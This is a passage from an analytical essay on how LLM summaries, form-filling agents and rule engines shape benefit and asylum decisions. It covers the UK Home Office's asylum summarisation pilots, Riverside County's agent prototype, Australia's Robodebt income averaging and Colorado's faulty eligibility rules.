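Omissions also seem to be more common than inventions, at least in medicine. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of notes that LLMs had written from consultations. They found inventions in 1.47% of the sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%. Refining the prompts brought major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for human note-takers, though the research team included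 staff of a company that develops such software.

Overgeneralisation may be much more frequent. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 LLM summaries with the original scientific texts. Three of the ten models, including GPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when told to be accurate. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in LLM summaries than in human ones. Dropping "in this group of patients" from a summary of a study is a similar mistake to dropping "most days" from a summary of an interview, although the two kinds of text differ.

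Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used records much closer to a benefits file. He took the care records of 617 older people from a London council, made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped, and had several models summarise both. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and understated women's needs more often. In one pair, it described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, so the bias isn't inherent in LLM summaries. But an official who sees only one summary couldn't notice the bias, because each version sounds reasonable by itself.

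Open Rights Group's legal opinion lists other risks from earlier research. LLMs can neglect the middle of a long text, and they struggle with ambiguity and with things a narrator only implies. They may also be less accurate about cultures that appear rarely in English-language text. These risks are relevant to asylum interviews, but the research the opinion cites is about summarising and language models in general. The three 2025 studies also predate the strongest current models, which may make fewer errors.

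### "Lives and eats with family"

Suppose an LLM condenses Ms A's file to "Ms A, 67, lives and eats with family." The file gives some support for this, since she lives with her daughter and the letter says the family eats together. But the summary omits her statement that she cooks for herself most days. It also implies that she normally eats with her family, although the letter doesn't say how often they eat together. And it presents the question as settled, when the interview and the letter suggest different answers.

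Eating together isn't the legal test either, since a claimant can buy and cook her own dinner and eat it with her daughter's family. But an official who reads that she "eats with family" will probably treat her as part of her daughter's household, and she may lose her claim.

The same file supports a different line: "Ms A, 67, lives with her daughter and cooks for herself." This line suggests a separate household. A reviewer who checked each line against the file only for false statements could pass both.

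A better summary would be something like "Interview: cooks for herself most days. Letter: family eats together, frequency not given. Nothing on file about who buys the food." The last sentence is the most useful because it would prompt the official to ring Ms A and ask. To produce it reliably, though, the model would need the household rule in its prompt and would have to work out which facts the rule requires but the file lacks, which is a large part of interpreting the case.

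### The Home Office pilots of 2024

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat-style assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in applicants' countries of origin. The Home Office tried each tool in two decision-making units, which it chose for availability rather than representativeness.

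| | Asylum Case Summarisation | Asylum Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
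| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

Summaries saved caseworkers 23 minutes, or 32%, of the time they spent reviewing transcripts, which implies that reviewing took roughly 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The 37 minutes for APS were about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Participants logged these times themselves.

Of the ACS users who answered the survey, 77% said the tool helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Some interviewees said it saved them little time because the summary had no references showing where to find information in the transcript. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot technically simple.

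Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) attributes this complaint to the policy search tool (APS), but the Home Office reports it for the case summarisation tool (ACS). APS users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. In the APS survey, 79% of respondents were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately, and 5%, or about two people, were not.

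Technical specialists checked every ACS summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. In a survey of users who received the remaining summaries, 23% of the 26 respondents, or about six people, said they were not fully confident in them. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by Alsherif and Deen (2026), reports this as "23% of caseworkers", which makes the finding sound much firmer than it is. Still, it is striking that these users had doubts about summaries that specialists had already approved.

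### What the pilots could not show

The Home Office's main safeguard is that a caseworker reviews the summary before a decision is made. The pilot did not test how well this works, because the specialists had removed the flawed summaries before caseworkers could see them. Evidence on how likely reviewers are to correct errors has to come from other sources.

The screening could also have exaggerated the time savings. If the 9% came mostly from long or confusing interviews, removing them left the test group with easier transcripts. The Home Office does not report removing similar cases from the comparison group.

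The Home Office had reviewers check the quality of some decisions from each group (a dip-sample). They upheld a similar proportion in both, and none of their reasons for rejecting a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office concludes that ACS "did not impact on decision quality". That conclusion is too strong, because the Home Office doesn't give the sample size and these decisions too had relied only on summaries that the specialists had passed.

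By a rough calculation, a sample this small could miss a near doubling in the rate of wrong decisions. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, includes the Home Office's own quality scores. In the year to March 2025, assessors rated 7% of sampled decisions as unsatisfactory and probably wrong. If that was the rate without ACS, and reviewers had checked all 95 comparison cases and all 334 test cases, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 3 percentage points. The rate with the tool would have had to reach about 13% before the difference clearly stood out from chance. If reviewers checked only a dip-sample of those cases, the increase would have had to be larger still.

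The scores also have problems. The dip-sample used Calibre, the Home Office's system for recording quality assessments. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated from Calibre data that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's figure was 62%, and they could not reconcile the two. In the year to March 2025, senior caseworkers checked technical specialists' assessments of decisions and rated only 28% of those assessments satisfactory. Staff with the title of technical specialist also screened the ACS summaries, so the 9% may not include every flawed summary.

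None of the 11 users interviewed by the Home Office felt that the tool had influenced them, or that it could, "as it does not replace any stage in the process". But a tool can influence a stage without replacing it. Users also said that the summary orientated them to the basis of the claim, and a caseworker who starts with an idea of what a claim is about will read the transcript with that idea in mind.

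People often misjudge what influences them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which participants failed to report things that had demonstrably affected their judgements. The interviewees may have been right about what influenced them, but to find out, the Home Office would need to compare decisions made on the same transcript with different summaries.

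### When the tools came into use

Tuckett and Open Rights Group agree that APS reached all asylum decision-making units by July 2025. The Home Office had planned to roll out ACS in January 2026, but on 24 March it was still "awaiting operationalisation", according to the minister Alex Norris's written answers to Parliament (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

The statements from April are harder to reconcile. On 20 April, Norris described both tools as "in use" but said in the same answer that ACS had "not yet been rolled out operationally". Tapp, a second Home Office minister, said in another answer that day (*Asylum*, 2026) that full rollout was due that month. On 28 April, Norris confirmed that ACS had become operational the day before. Open Rights Group also dates the rollout to April, so the only remaining conflict is over "in use", which may refer to a few people who already had access. When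 Tuckett's inspectors surveyed caseworkers in the summer of 2025, six of the 252 who answered said they had used ACS.

In the same survey, 95 caseworkers had used APS and 142 had used no AI tool. Of the 138 who gave an opinion on the tools they had used, 72 agreed that the tools were accurate and relevant and 21 disagreed. The question covered all AI tools together, so the answers don't show what caseworkers thought of APS alone. Tuckett describes the effectiveness and reliability of APS as "varied". His inspectors also found evidence that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters.

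*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (Open Rights Group, October 2026), based on a six-month investigation, identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o. This 2024 model is one of those that overgeneralised in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. According to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), no published government document names the model. The Home Office has also refused to release the prompt, which contains any instructions the model has about which facts are relevant to an asylum claim. Nobody outside the department can therefore check whether those instructions are consistent with the law.

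### Checks after the rollout

Since the rollout, specialists at the Home Office have checked 203 summaries and failed 45 (22%) at the first review. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged. Of these, 30 failed the second review, or 15% of the original sample. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' conclusion that both failure rates are significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

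They are higher, but the two exercises used different criteria. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. According to a freedom of information reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary now fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. A reviewer could still fail a summary with a serious omission as not useful. However, "Ms A lives and eats with family" might well pass, since it is consistent with the file and gives the official a rough idea of the case.

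Open Rights Group says that the 203 summaries were 0.3% of those ACS generated between April and July. The Home Office hasn't disclosed the total, so this is an estimate that assumes one summary for each of the roughly 17,500 cases the department handles a month, over four months. The true share is probably higher, because ACS had been operational for only about three months by the end of July and some cases may not have needed a summary. However, it would have to be many times higher for the checks to cover a large part of the output.

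Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If roughly 15% of summaries were unfit for use, there should have been far more than seven to report. Caseworkers may have missed the problems or not bothered to report them.

There is less information about APS. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it with the department's country policy team. In August his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that this testing had stopped. The only published evidence on its accuracy is how confident users felt, which is a poor measure of omissions they could not see.

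### The legal opinion of March 2026

Three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, wrote the opinion for Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tools. They stress that ACS and APS create new text, whereas an index only points to existing text. If a caseworker relies on the new text "at the expense of" the sources, and it omits something relevant, there is a significant risk that the caseworker will miss evidence the law requires them to consider. An inaccurate summary could also lead to a decision based on a material mistake of fact. The barristers add that the Home Office has a duty to investigate the tools' accuracy and their effect on decisions, and would be at significant risk of breaching that duty without adequate assessment and monitoring.

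Their firmest conclusion is that asylum seekers have a right to know that AI is being used in their case and to receive the summary, and that the failure to tell them is "likely to be unlawful". An applicant can obtain the transcript and the audio recording of the interview but doesn't see the summary, although nobody is better placed to spot what it leaves out. Turley confirmed in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell applicants about the use of AI.

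Alsherif and Deen say the opinion found the tools themselves "likely unlawful", which is broader than what the barristers wrote. Most of the barristers' other points concern risks that depend on how caseworkers use the summaries and what safeguards exist. The barristers worked from public information, before ACS was operational, for a client with a clear position on the issue. Their argument about relevant evidence rests on well-established law, but it would succeed in a particular case only if the caseworker had relied on the summary instead of the transcript. An applicant who doesn't know the summary exists will find that very hard to prove.

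### The defence that the tools only assist

Norris told Parliament in March that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". The Home Office took the same position in October, when a spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers decide claims and use AI only to help navigate interview records and policy information (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026).

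This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ACS decides claims. But critics have mostly argued that a human in the loop may still base a decision on inaccurate information in a summary, as Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove said in Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* in 2025. Norris himself said on 21 April that AI provides information that can "further inform choices".

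The stronger part of the defence is that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. Alsherif and Deen object that nobody requires them to check the AI's output against the source. Both can be true, because a caseworker can read a whole transcript without comparing it line by line with the summary. If caseworkers read everything, they can still interpret the case themselves, and a bad summary does limited damage. In its quality checks, the Home Office assesses whether the caseworker considered all the documents. But a finished decision that mentions the interview doesn't show whether the caseworker read the transcript or took the facts from the summary.

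Illingworth argues that the 23 minutes saved come out of the time spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This suspicion is reasonable but not proven, because the pilot did not record how much of each transcript people read. Someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster, and 49 minutes is enough to read nearly 12,000 words at an ordinary speed. Many caseworkers also conducted the interview themselves and may use the summary to refresh their memory.

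Pressure to meet targets gives caseworkers a reason to read less. In Tuckett's survey, half disagreed that they regularly met their targets, and 84% thought that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output. A caseworker under this pressure who has a fluent one-page summary of a 50-page transcript will be tempted to skim the transcript, whatever the instructions require.

It isn't clear that the tools have made the system faster either. Open Rights Group calculates that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing and priorities also affect these figures, so they don't show that ACS slowed the system down, but they don't support the idea that saving minutes on transcripts has made decisions quicker overall.

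The chief inspector's office has asked Open Rights Group for more information as it chooses its inspection topics for next year, though it will not confirm whether the tools will be included. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations. To learn whether caseworkers notice what a summary leaves out, the department would have to give them summaries that no specialist has screened, and then compare their decisions with the full transcripts.

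## Software that fills in forms and database fields

An official who reads "lives and eats with family" in a summary might wonder how often they eat together. A number in a database field for household size is much less likely to prompt that question. Filling in fields seems like the most clerical part of a decision, and it often is. Someone who copies Ms A's date of birth from an identity card has to be careful but has nothing to interpret.

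Household size is harder because no document in her file states it. To fill in the field, a person or program has to decide whether she and her daughter form one household. The field doesn't accept "probably one", so whoever enters a value has applied a legal category to the facts, even if they thought they were only completing a form.

### Household size: 2

Suppose a tool enters "2". SNAP benefits start from a maximum that depends on the size of the household, less 30% of its net income, which is what remains after certain deductions. For *n* people with a maximum of *M*(*n*) and a combined net income of *I*, the monthly benefit is

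*M*(*n*) − 0.3 × *I*.

In an invented example, Ms A has a net income of $600 a month, her daughter has $2,500, and the maximum is $300 for one person and $550 for two. As a household of one, Ms A gets 300 − 180 = $120. As a household of two, they have a combined income of $3,100, and 550 − 930 is below zero, so she gets nothing. The arithmetic is correct both times, so checking it would not reveal the open question about her dinners.

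Later checks can make the entry look more reliable. The agency may compare the daughter's wages with her employer's records and find that they match exactly, although her wages matter only if "2" is right. If the agency writes in the refusal notice that the household's income is too high, Ms A may recognise the figures and assume that the agency is right.

The tool could arrive at "2" without miscopying anything. It might count the people at her address, or reuse a household size that was correct on an application to another programme that defines a household differently.

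### Form-filling agents in Riverside County

The main attraction of form-filling agents is that they can reuse data across programmes. Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the 'human relationship'* describes a 2025 prototype that Riverside County, California, tried out with Nava, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit Amplifi. A caseworker gives the LLM-based agent a client's name and the web address of an application form. The agent searches the county's case management system and other databases for matching data, fills in the form and lists the fields it could not complete. The caseworker can edit anything before submitting the form.

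Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* reports that Nava changed the design during the 2026 pilot. The agent now scans the form for missing information before it starts, so the caseworker can ask for something like a medical record while the client is still in the room. It marks each field it filled in and explains why it chose the data. It hides other processing details unless the caseworker opens them, because staff said the details were distracting during conversations with clients.

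These features should help with copying errors. If the agent enters an old phone number, the caseworker can see that it came from a database and ask the client whether it is current. The features would help less with Ms A's household. An explanation that the county's records show two people at her address would be true, and a caseworker could easily accept it without thinking about how SNAP defines a household. The check for missing information wouldn't flag the field, because it isn't empty. The best safeguard here is that the caseworker is sitting with the applicant and can ask who buys the food, provided they realise that it matters.

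There is little evidence on how well this works. Nava Labs, the company's research division, describes a four-month pilot with 20 public-facing staff from February to June 2026, and Route Fifty counted about a dozen users in the second phase. In usability tests, staff reported significant time savings. Digital Government Hub's *AI Agents for Streamlining Safety Net Applications* says the project's evaluation covers accuracy, consistency and appropriate oversight. Nava (2026) announced an online presentation of the results in August, but neither the announcement nor Route Fifty's articles give figures for accuracy or time saved.

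The number of fields caseworkers corrected would not by itself show how well they had reviewed the entries. If they changed 2% of the entries, the agent might have got 2% wrong, or it might have got 10% wrong and the caseworkers missed most of the errors. To find out which, someone would have to check a sample of submitted forms against the original documents and each programme's rules.

The Riverside agent helps people apply and does not decide whether they are eligible. The agency that receives the application can still interview the applicant and verify the information on the form. But the form may be the agency's first account of the household, and the applicant has vouched for it. The human review could also shrink. Stephen Rockwell, who works on the project, told Queram that his "holy grail" is an agent that pulls existing data and submits the application itself (*Elevating Empathy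 Over Bureaucracy With AI Agents*, 2025).

### A year's income in 26 equal parts

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits that ran from 2015 to 2019, is the best-known case of a data operation that misapplied a rule. BTW Media describes the scheme, which used no LLM, as a combination of rules, data matching and administration by both software and people.

Under the Social Security Act, the payment a person could receive for a fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services had each person's fortnightly income reports, and the tax office had annual pay figures from employers. *Operation Myrtleford* (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026) describes how the scheme combined them. The system spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average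 was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded money back if they failed to.

In a simplified example, a person earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and nothing between January and June. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

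| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | No claim made | A$50 |

This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. On the averaged figures, they received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435.

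Dividing annual income by 26 in effect replaced the rule "income in this fortnight" with a different one, "one twenty-sixth of the year's income", though it looks like a mere change of data format. The two rules agree only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by the writer of an expert report for the later public inquiry, points out that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students.

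The system often averaged income over whatever period the employer had given to the tax office, so the dates entered could determine whether there was a debt. If the employer in this example had entered July to December, the average would have been A$2,000 for those 13 fortnights and there would have been no debt. A full-year entry was badly misleading for benefits, although it was acceptable for tax. Employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year, according to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

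Some people logged on and confirmed that the employer's name and the annual amount were right, as the letter instructed. Nobody had warned them that the department would then average the amount and use it to raise a debt. They had no chance to check what the department inferred from the data they had confirmed.

Officials recognised that Robodebt's use of averaging raised a legal question. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way income was assessed would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the department's staff while the proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

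In November 2019 the Federal Court declared that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged income that a debt existed. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

### What the compliance officers had done

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the removal of human intervention from Robodebt "a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in Information Age, *Crude and cruel*). It found that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the online phase (quoted in Murray, Cheong and Paterson, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023).

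Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records only started an inquiry. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They looked through the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the mismatch, required the employer to give more specific pay information. Under the online system, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to find the evidence. Some debts went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, 76% of people who had gone through the online process had debts based on averaging.

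A human in the loop would not necessarily have prevented this. In the manual version the department ran in 2015, staff also relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond. Staff became more involved again after 2016, but averaging continued. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews in the online phase before 2017 and 928,751 in the two programmes that followed. About four-fifths of the reviews came after the phase in which the Commission found no meaningful human intervention.

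The older procedure protected people because officers found out what someone had earned in the relevant fortnights. A clerk who divided the annual figure by 26 and signed the result would have produced the same A$5,850 debt. Officers sometimes averaged income under the older procedure too, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their actual income.

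IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who summed up the main message of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme as "There should have been a human in the loop". The Commission's formal recommendations on automated decisions are less specific about that. The Commission (2023) asked for a clear path to review, plain-language explanations of how the automation works, and access for independent experts to the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. None of these requires an official to interpret each case before the decision. They mostly make it easier to hold an agency to account afterwards, which would have helped with Robodebt because one faulty method affected so many people.

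### The time and errors that copying costs

Making officials type everything themselves would be a poor response. Code for America's *Identifying Use Cases for AI in Medicaid Delivery* includes a typical complaint from eligibility workers that they have to re-enter the same client data by hand, "which is slow and causes errors". In Riverside, frontline staff spend about half their time navigating benefit applications. Applicants gain no dignity from having a person retype their address, and they can lose a benefit because of a mistyped birth date, just as they can because of a misread rule.

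There is some evidence that better tools save time. Code for America tested a browser extension for SNAP cases with seven caseworkers and four supervisors in Washington, DC. Its *Shoulder to Shoulder* reports that processing time fell by around 13% over four weeks. In surveys, caseworkers also said the tool helped them make more accurate determinations at the first attempt, but the group was very small. If an agency saved 13% of a two-hour case, the official would have about 16 minutes to ring Ms A and ask about the dinners, though the agency might give the official more cases instead.

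So someone who values human interpretation has good reason to want software to do the copying. But proposals often group copying with other work. Code for America suggests automatically filling in the eligibility system's screens and giving workers easy access to the source documents for checking. This seems sensible for names, dates and addresses. Code for America also suggests using AI to "construct a complete view of the members of a household" by linking records across programmes. Software can reasonably infer that two records describe the same person, but whether that person belongs to Ms A's SNAP household is a legal question. Code for America advises against using generative AI where a critical decision needs human judgement, and household membership can easily be such a decision.

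### When two officials would enter different values

Filling in a field is classification rather than clerical entry if two competent officials who know the facts could enter different values. Whoever fills in such a field is interpreting the rule.

| Field | Could the officials differ? | Type of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ms A's date of birth | No | Clerical |
| Her daughter's pay last month | No, if they have the payslip | Clerical |
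| Household size of someone who lives alone | No | Clerical |
| Ms A's household size | Yes | Classification |
| Whether a disability prevents someone from buying and preparing meals | Yes, in borderline cases | Classification |

Filling in the same field can be clerical work for one applicant and require judgment for another. An agency therefore can't approve automatic entry of "household size" for every applicant, though it could allow it for people who live alone and send other cases to an official.

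The condition that the officials know the facts matters. Any two officials with the payslips would enter the same income for a fortnight, so the Robodebt field is clerical. If they had only an annual total, they would have nowhere to copy the answer from, and a competent official would leave the field blank and ask. Software that fills it in anyway is guessing at a fact, which can do as much damage as misreading a rule.

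An agency could run the test on old files by having two experienced officials fill in the same fields independently and then discuss every difference. If one official realizes they missed a letter in the file, the difference was a slip. If both have read everything and stand by their values, the field needed interpretation. The distinction may also matter legally, because the EU AI Act treats some preparatory tasks as posing less risk than the assessment that follows.

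Agreement between officials can mislead if it comes from an instruction. Suppose a manual told staff that one shared dinner a week makes a shared household. Any two officials would then enter "2" for Ms A, and the entry would seem clerical. But whoever wrote the manual would already have interpreted "shared household", as a programmer does when coding a rule.

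## Software that interprets the rules

A caseworker who suspects that the manual is wrong about shared households can read what it says, but when software interprets the rule, there may be no text to check. Agencies use two kinds of software for this. In a rule engine, whoever wrote the code has already interpreted the rule. An LLM policy assistant interprets the rule again each time a caseworker asks a question, and its interpretation may change with the wording of the question.

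### "Customarily" as a line of code

A programmer has to replace "customarily" with a condition that a rule engine can evaluate. Suppose Ms A buys and cooks her own food six days a week and eats with her daughter's family on Sundays. Her household size depends on how the programmer writes the condition.

| Condition in the code | Value for Ms A | Household size |
|---|---|---|
| If she shares any meals at home, count her with her daughter | Yes | 2 |
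| If she buys and cooks her own food on more than half the days, count her separately | Six days | 1 |
| Ask the caseworker whether she customarily buys and prepares food separately | Yes or no | 1 or 2 |

Counting any shared meal misreads the regulation, because eating together isn't the test. A threshold of half the days is more reasonable, but the definition doesn't specify that "customarily" means more than half the time. If the engine asks the caseworker, a person interprets the rule and the engine only calculates the result.

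*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008), an article on automated decisions in US agencies, describes a Florida system that worked in this last way for one rule. Before someone's cash assistance could be extended beyond the time limit, a worker interviewed them by telephone, decided whether their circumstances amounted to a "hardship" and entered the answer. So a rule engine can leave room for human interpretation, provided its designers notice that a word needs interpreting and the agency will pay someone to do it. Cost can also push agencies away from such rules, since counting days is much cheaper than interviewing someone about who buys the food. In Massachusetts, Citron reports, IT specialists talked agency decision-makers out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

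### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which covered Medicaid, food stamps (as SNAP was then called) and other programmes. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". The system stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law, and did not count phone bills as a household expense. Some mistakes favoured applicants, such as one that gave food stamps to students who didn't work the required 20 hours a week. Altogether, the system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and benefit calculations.

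Colorado's benefits system recommended each decision, and an eligibility worker reviewed the recommendation and issued the final decision. But the system kept no record of the facts and law behind each step, so a worker who doubted a result had little chance of tracing the rule that had produced it. Operating the software also kept workers busy. A moderately complex application could take a worker through 80 screens, according to a case study of the system by the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 because of errors in processing SNAP.

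Some workers did recognise wrong results. While programmers delayed repairs, workers typed in fictitious data to get round the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. The workers were still interpreting the rules, probably better than the software did, but they had to falsify the file to apply their interpretation. The cancer rule stayed in place for about two years, even though a newspaper had reported the problem.

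Most of the errors that Citron lists contradict fairly clear law. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes erroneous rules in benefits systems most often to mistake or inattention. Colorado is therefore good evidence that translating law into code can go badly wrong, but weaker evidence about how programmers handle questions the law leaves open. Citron also warns that distortions with less dramatic results are more likely to stay hidden, and a doubtful reading of "customarily" would be harder to find than a rule that denies Medicaid to cancer patients. If the code counted any shared meal as a shared household, Ms A would just get a notice that her household's income was too high. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), which encodes California's SNAP rules to check such notices, points out that the notice is often the only visible justification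 for a decision.

Citron argues that programmers who change a rule in this way make new policy without the authority to do so and without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule. This seems right for the household definition. A state may adopt its own policy where the federal provisions are unclear, so it could set the threshold at half the days. But an official with authority should make that choice, and a contractor might make it without realising it was a choice.

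A rule engine also has a large advantage over thousands of caseworkers who each interpret the rules themselves, because correcting a wrong rule corrects it for every later case. Since the agency interprets a word only once, several experts can spend a week debating what it means. *Rapid implementation of policy as code* (2020), by 18F, a former digital team in the US government, recommended that policy and technical staff write the rules and the code together. Usually, policy staff published a PDF and technical staff worked out what it meant, which left room for misinterpretation.

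### Asking an LLM to write the code

LLMs could take over some of that translation. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* summarises four experiments by two Georgetown University teams, the Beeck Center's Digital Benefits Network and the Massive Data Institute. The teams tested how well LLMs, mainly GPT-4o, handled SNAP and Medicaid rules from seven states, and finished in February 2025.

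In the simplest experiment, chatbots did better on eligibility questions when asked about one criterion at a time than when asked for all the criteria together. When given official policy documents, GPT-4o wrote summaries that were generally accurate but were often incomplete or included irrelevant rules. An incomplete summary might, for example, define a household accurately but leave out the exception for disabled people over 60.

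The researchers then tried using GPT-4o to extract rules in a form that a computer could use. Open-ended prompts gave unreliable results that changed with their wording, so the researchers wrote a template of the rules by hand and had the model fill in the values. The model did much better when it was given the policy documents. Without them, it got none of the income and asset limits right, but it did get all of the citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states.

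In the last experiment, GPT-4o wrote eligibility software from policy excerpts. A simple prompt produced unusable code. Detailed instructions worked best, but the code was still only partly correct. When GPT-4o worked in steps, from summary to logic to code, errors carried over from one step to the next and the final program didn't run.

Newer models write much better code than GPT-4o, so these failure rates are a poor guide to what an agency would get today. The template still matters, because an income table can be correct for households of one and two without showing which row applies to Ms A. Whoever writes the template decides whether household size is simply entered or has to be investigated.

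The Georgetown researchers conclude that people must review what the LLM produces, and they hope staff can review logic and code instead of writing programs. The human would then check the interpretation rather than make it. This is a good point to check, because one careful review covers every later applicant. But the reviewer has to compare the code with the regulation and recognise that "more than half the days" is an interpretation, chosen by a person or now produced by a model. Outsiders can't do this because, according to the Georgetown summary, no US government agency makes its eligibility code open source.

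*Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, quotes a state agency's claim that its AI system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". If that is accurate, no programmer chose how to interpret those rules, and a caseworker has nobody to ask why the system treats shared dinners as it does.

### A new reading for every question

An LLM policy assistant often relies on retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds passages in the policy manual that resemble the caseworker's question and adds them to the prompt, and the LLM uses them to write an answer. This can be a real help in finding the rule, because programme manuals can be thousands of pages long, as Ariel Kennan of the Beeck Center points out in Route Fifty's *How states can prepare to leverage AI for benefits eligibility*.

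Asking an assistant to apply the rule is riskier. A caseworker who has read the summary "lives and eats with family" might ask whether a woman who eats with her daughter's family belongs to their household. Another, who has read the interview notes from the same case, might ask whether a woman who cooks for herself most days is a separate household. An assistant might well answer yes to both, quoting the same definition each time. Each caseworker would have settled much of the interpretation by how they worded the question, probably without noticing.

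Supporters of using LLMs in legal interpretation think the models have been trained on enough text to identify what a word like "customarily" ordinarily means. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, argued that LLMs can usefully predict how ordinary people use words because their training data ranges from novels to comment threads. According to *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), proponents claim that LLMs are already "good enough" for judges to consider trusting them with interpretive work.

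*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim on 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a GPS device counts as a car "accessory". It put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. One wording asked whether the person was covered, "yes or no", another said "no or yes", and others asked whether the person was not covered. These small changes could reverse a model's conclusion. The models' answers agreed at best moderately with those of people who had judged the same disputes in an earlier survey. Fourteen of the models were open-weight, the other was GPT-4, and the test measured only the probability of a one-word answer. A current assistant that reasons before it answers may be more consistent.

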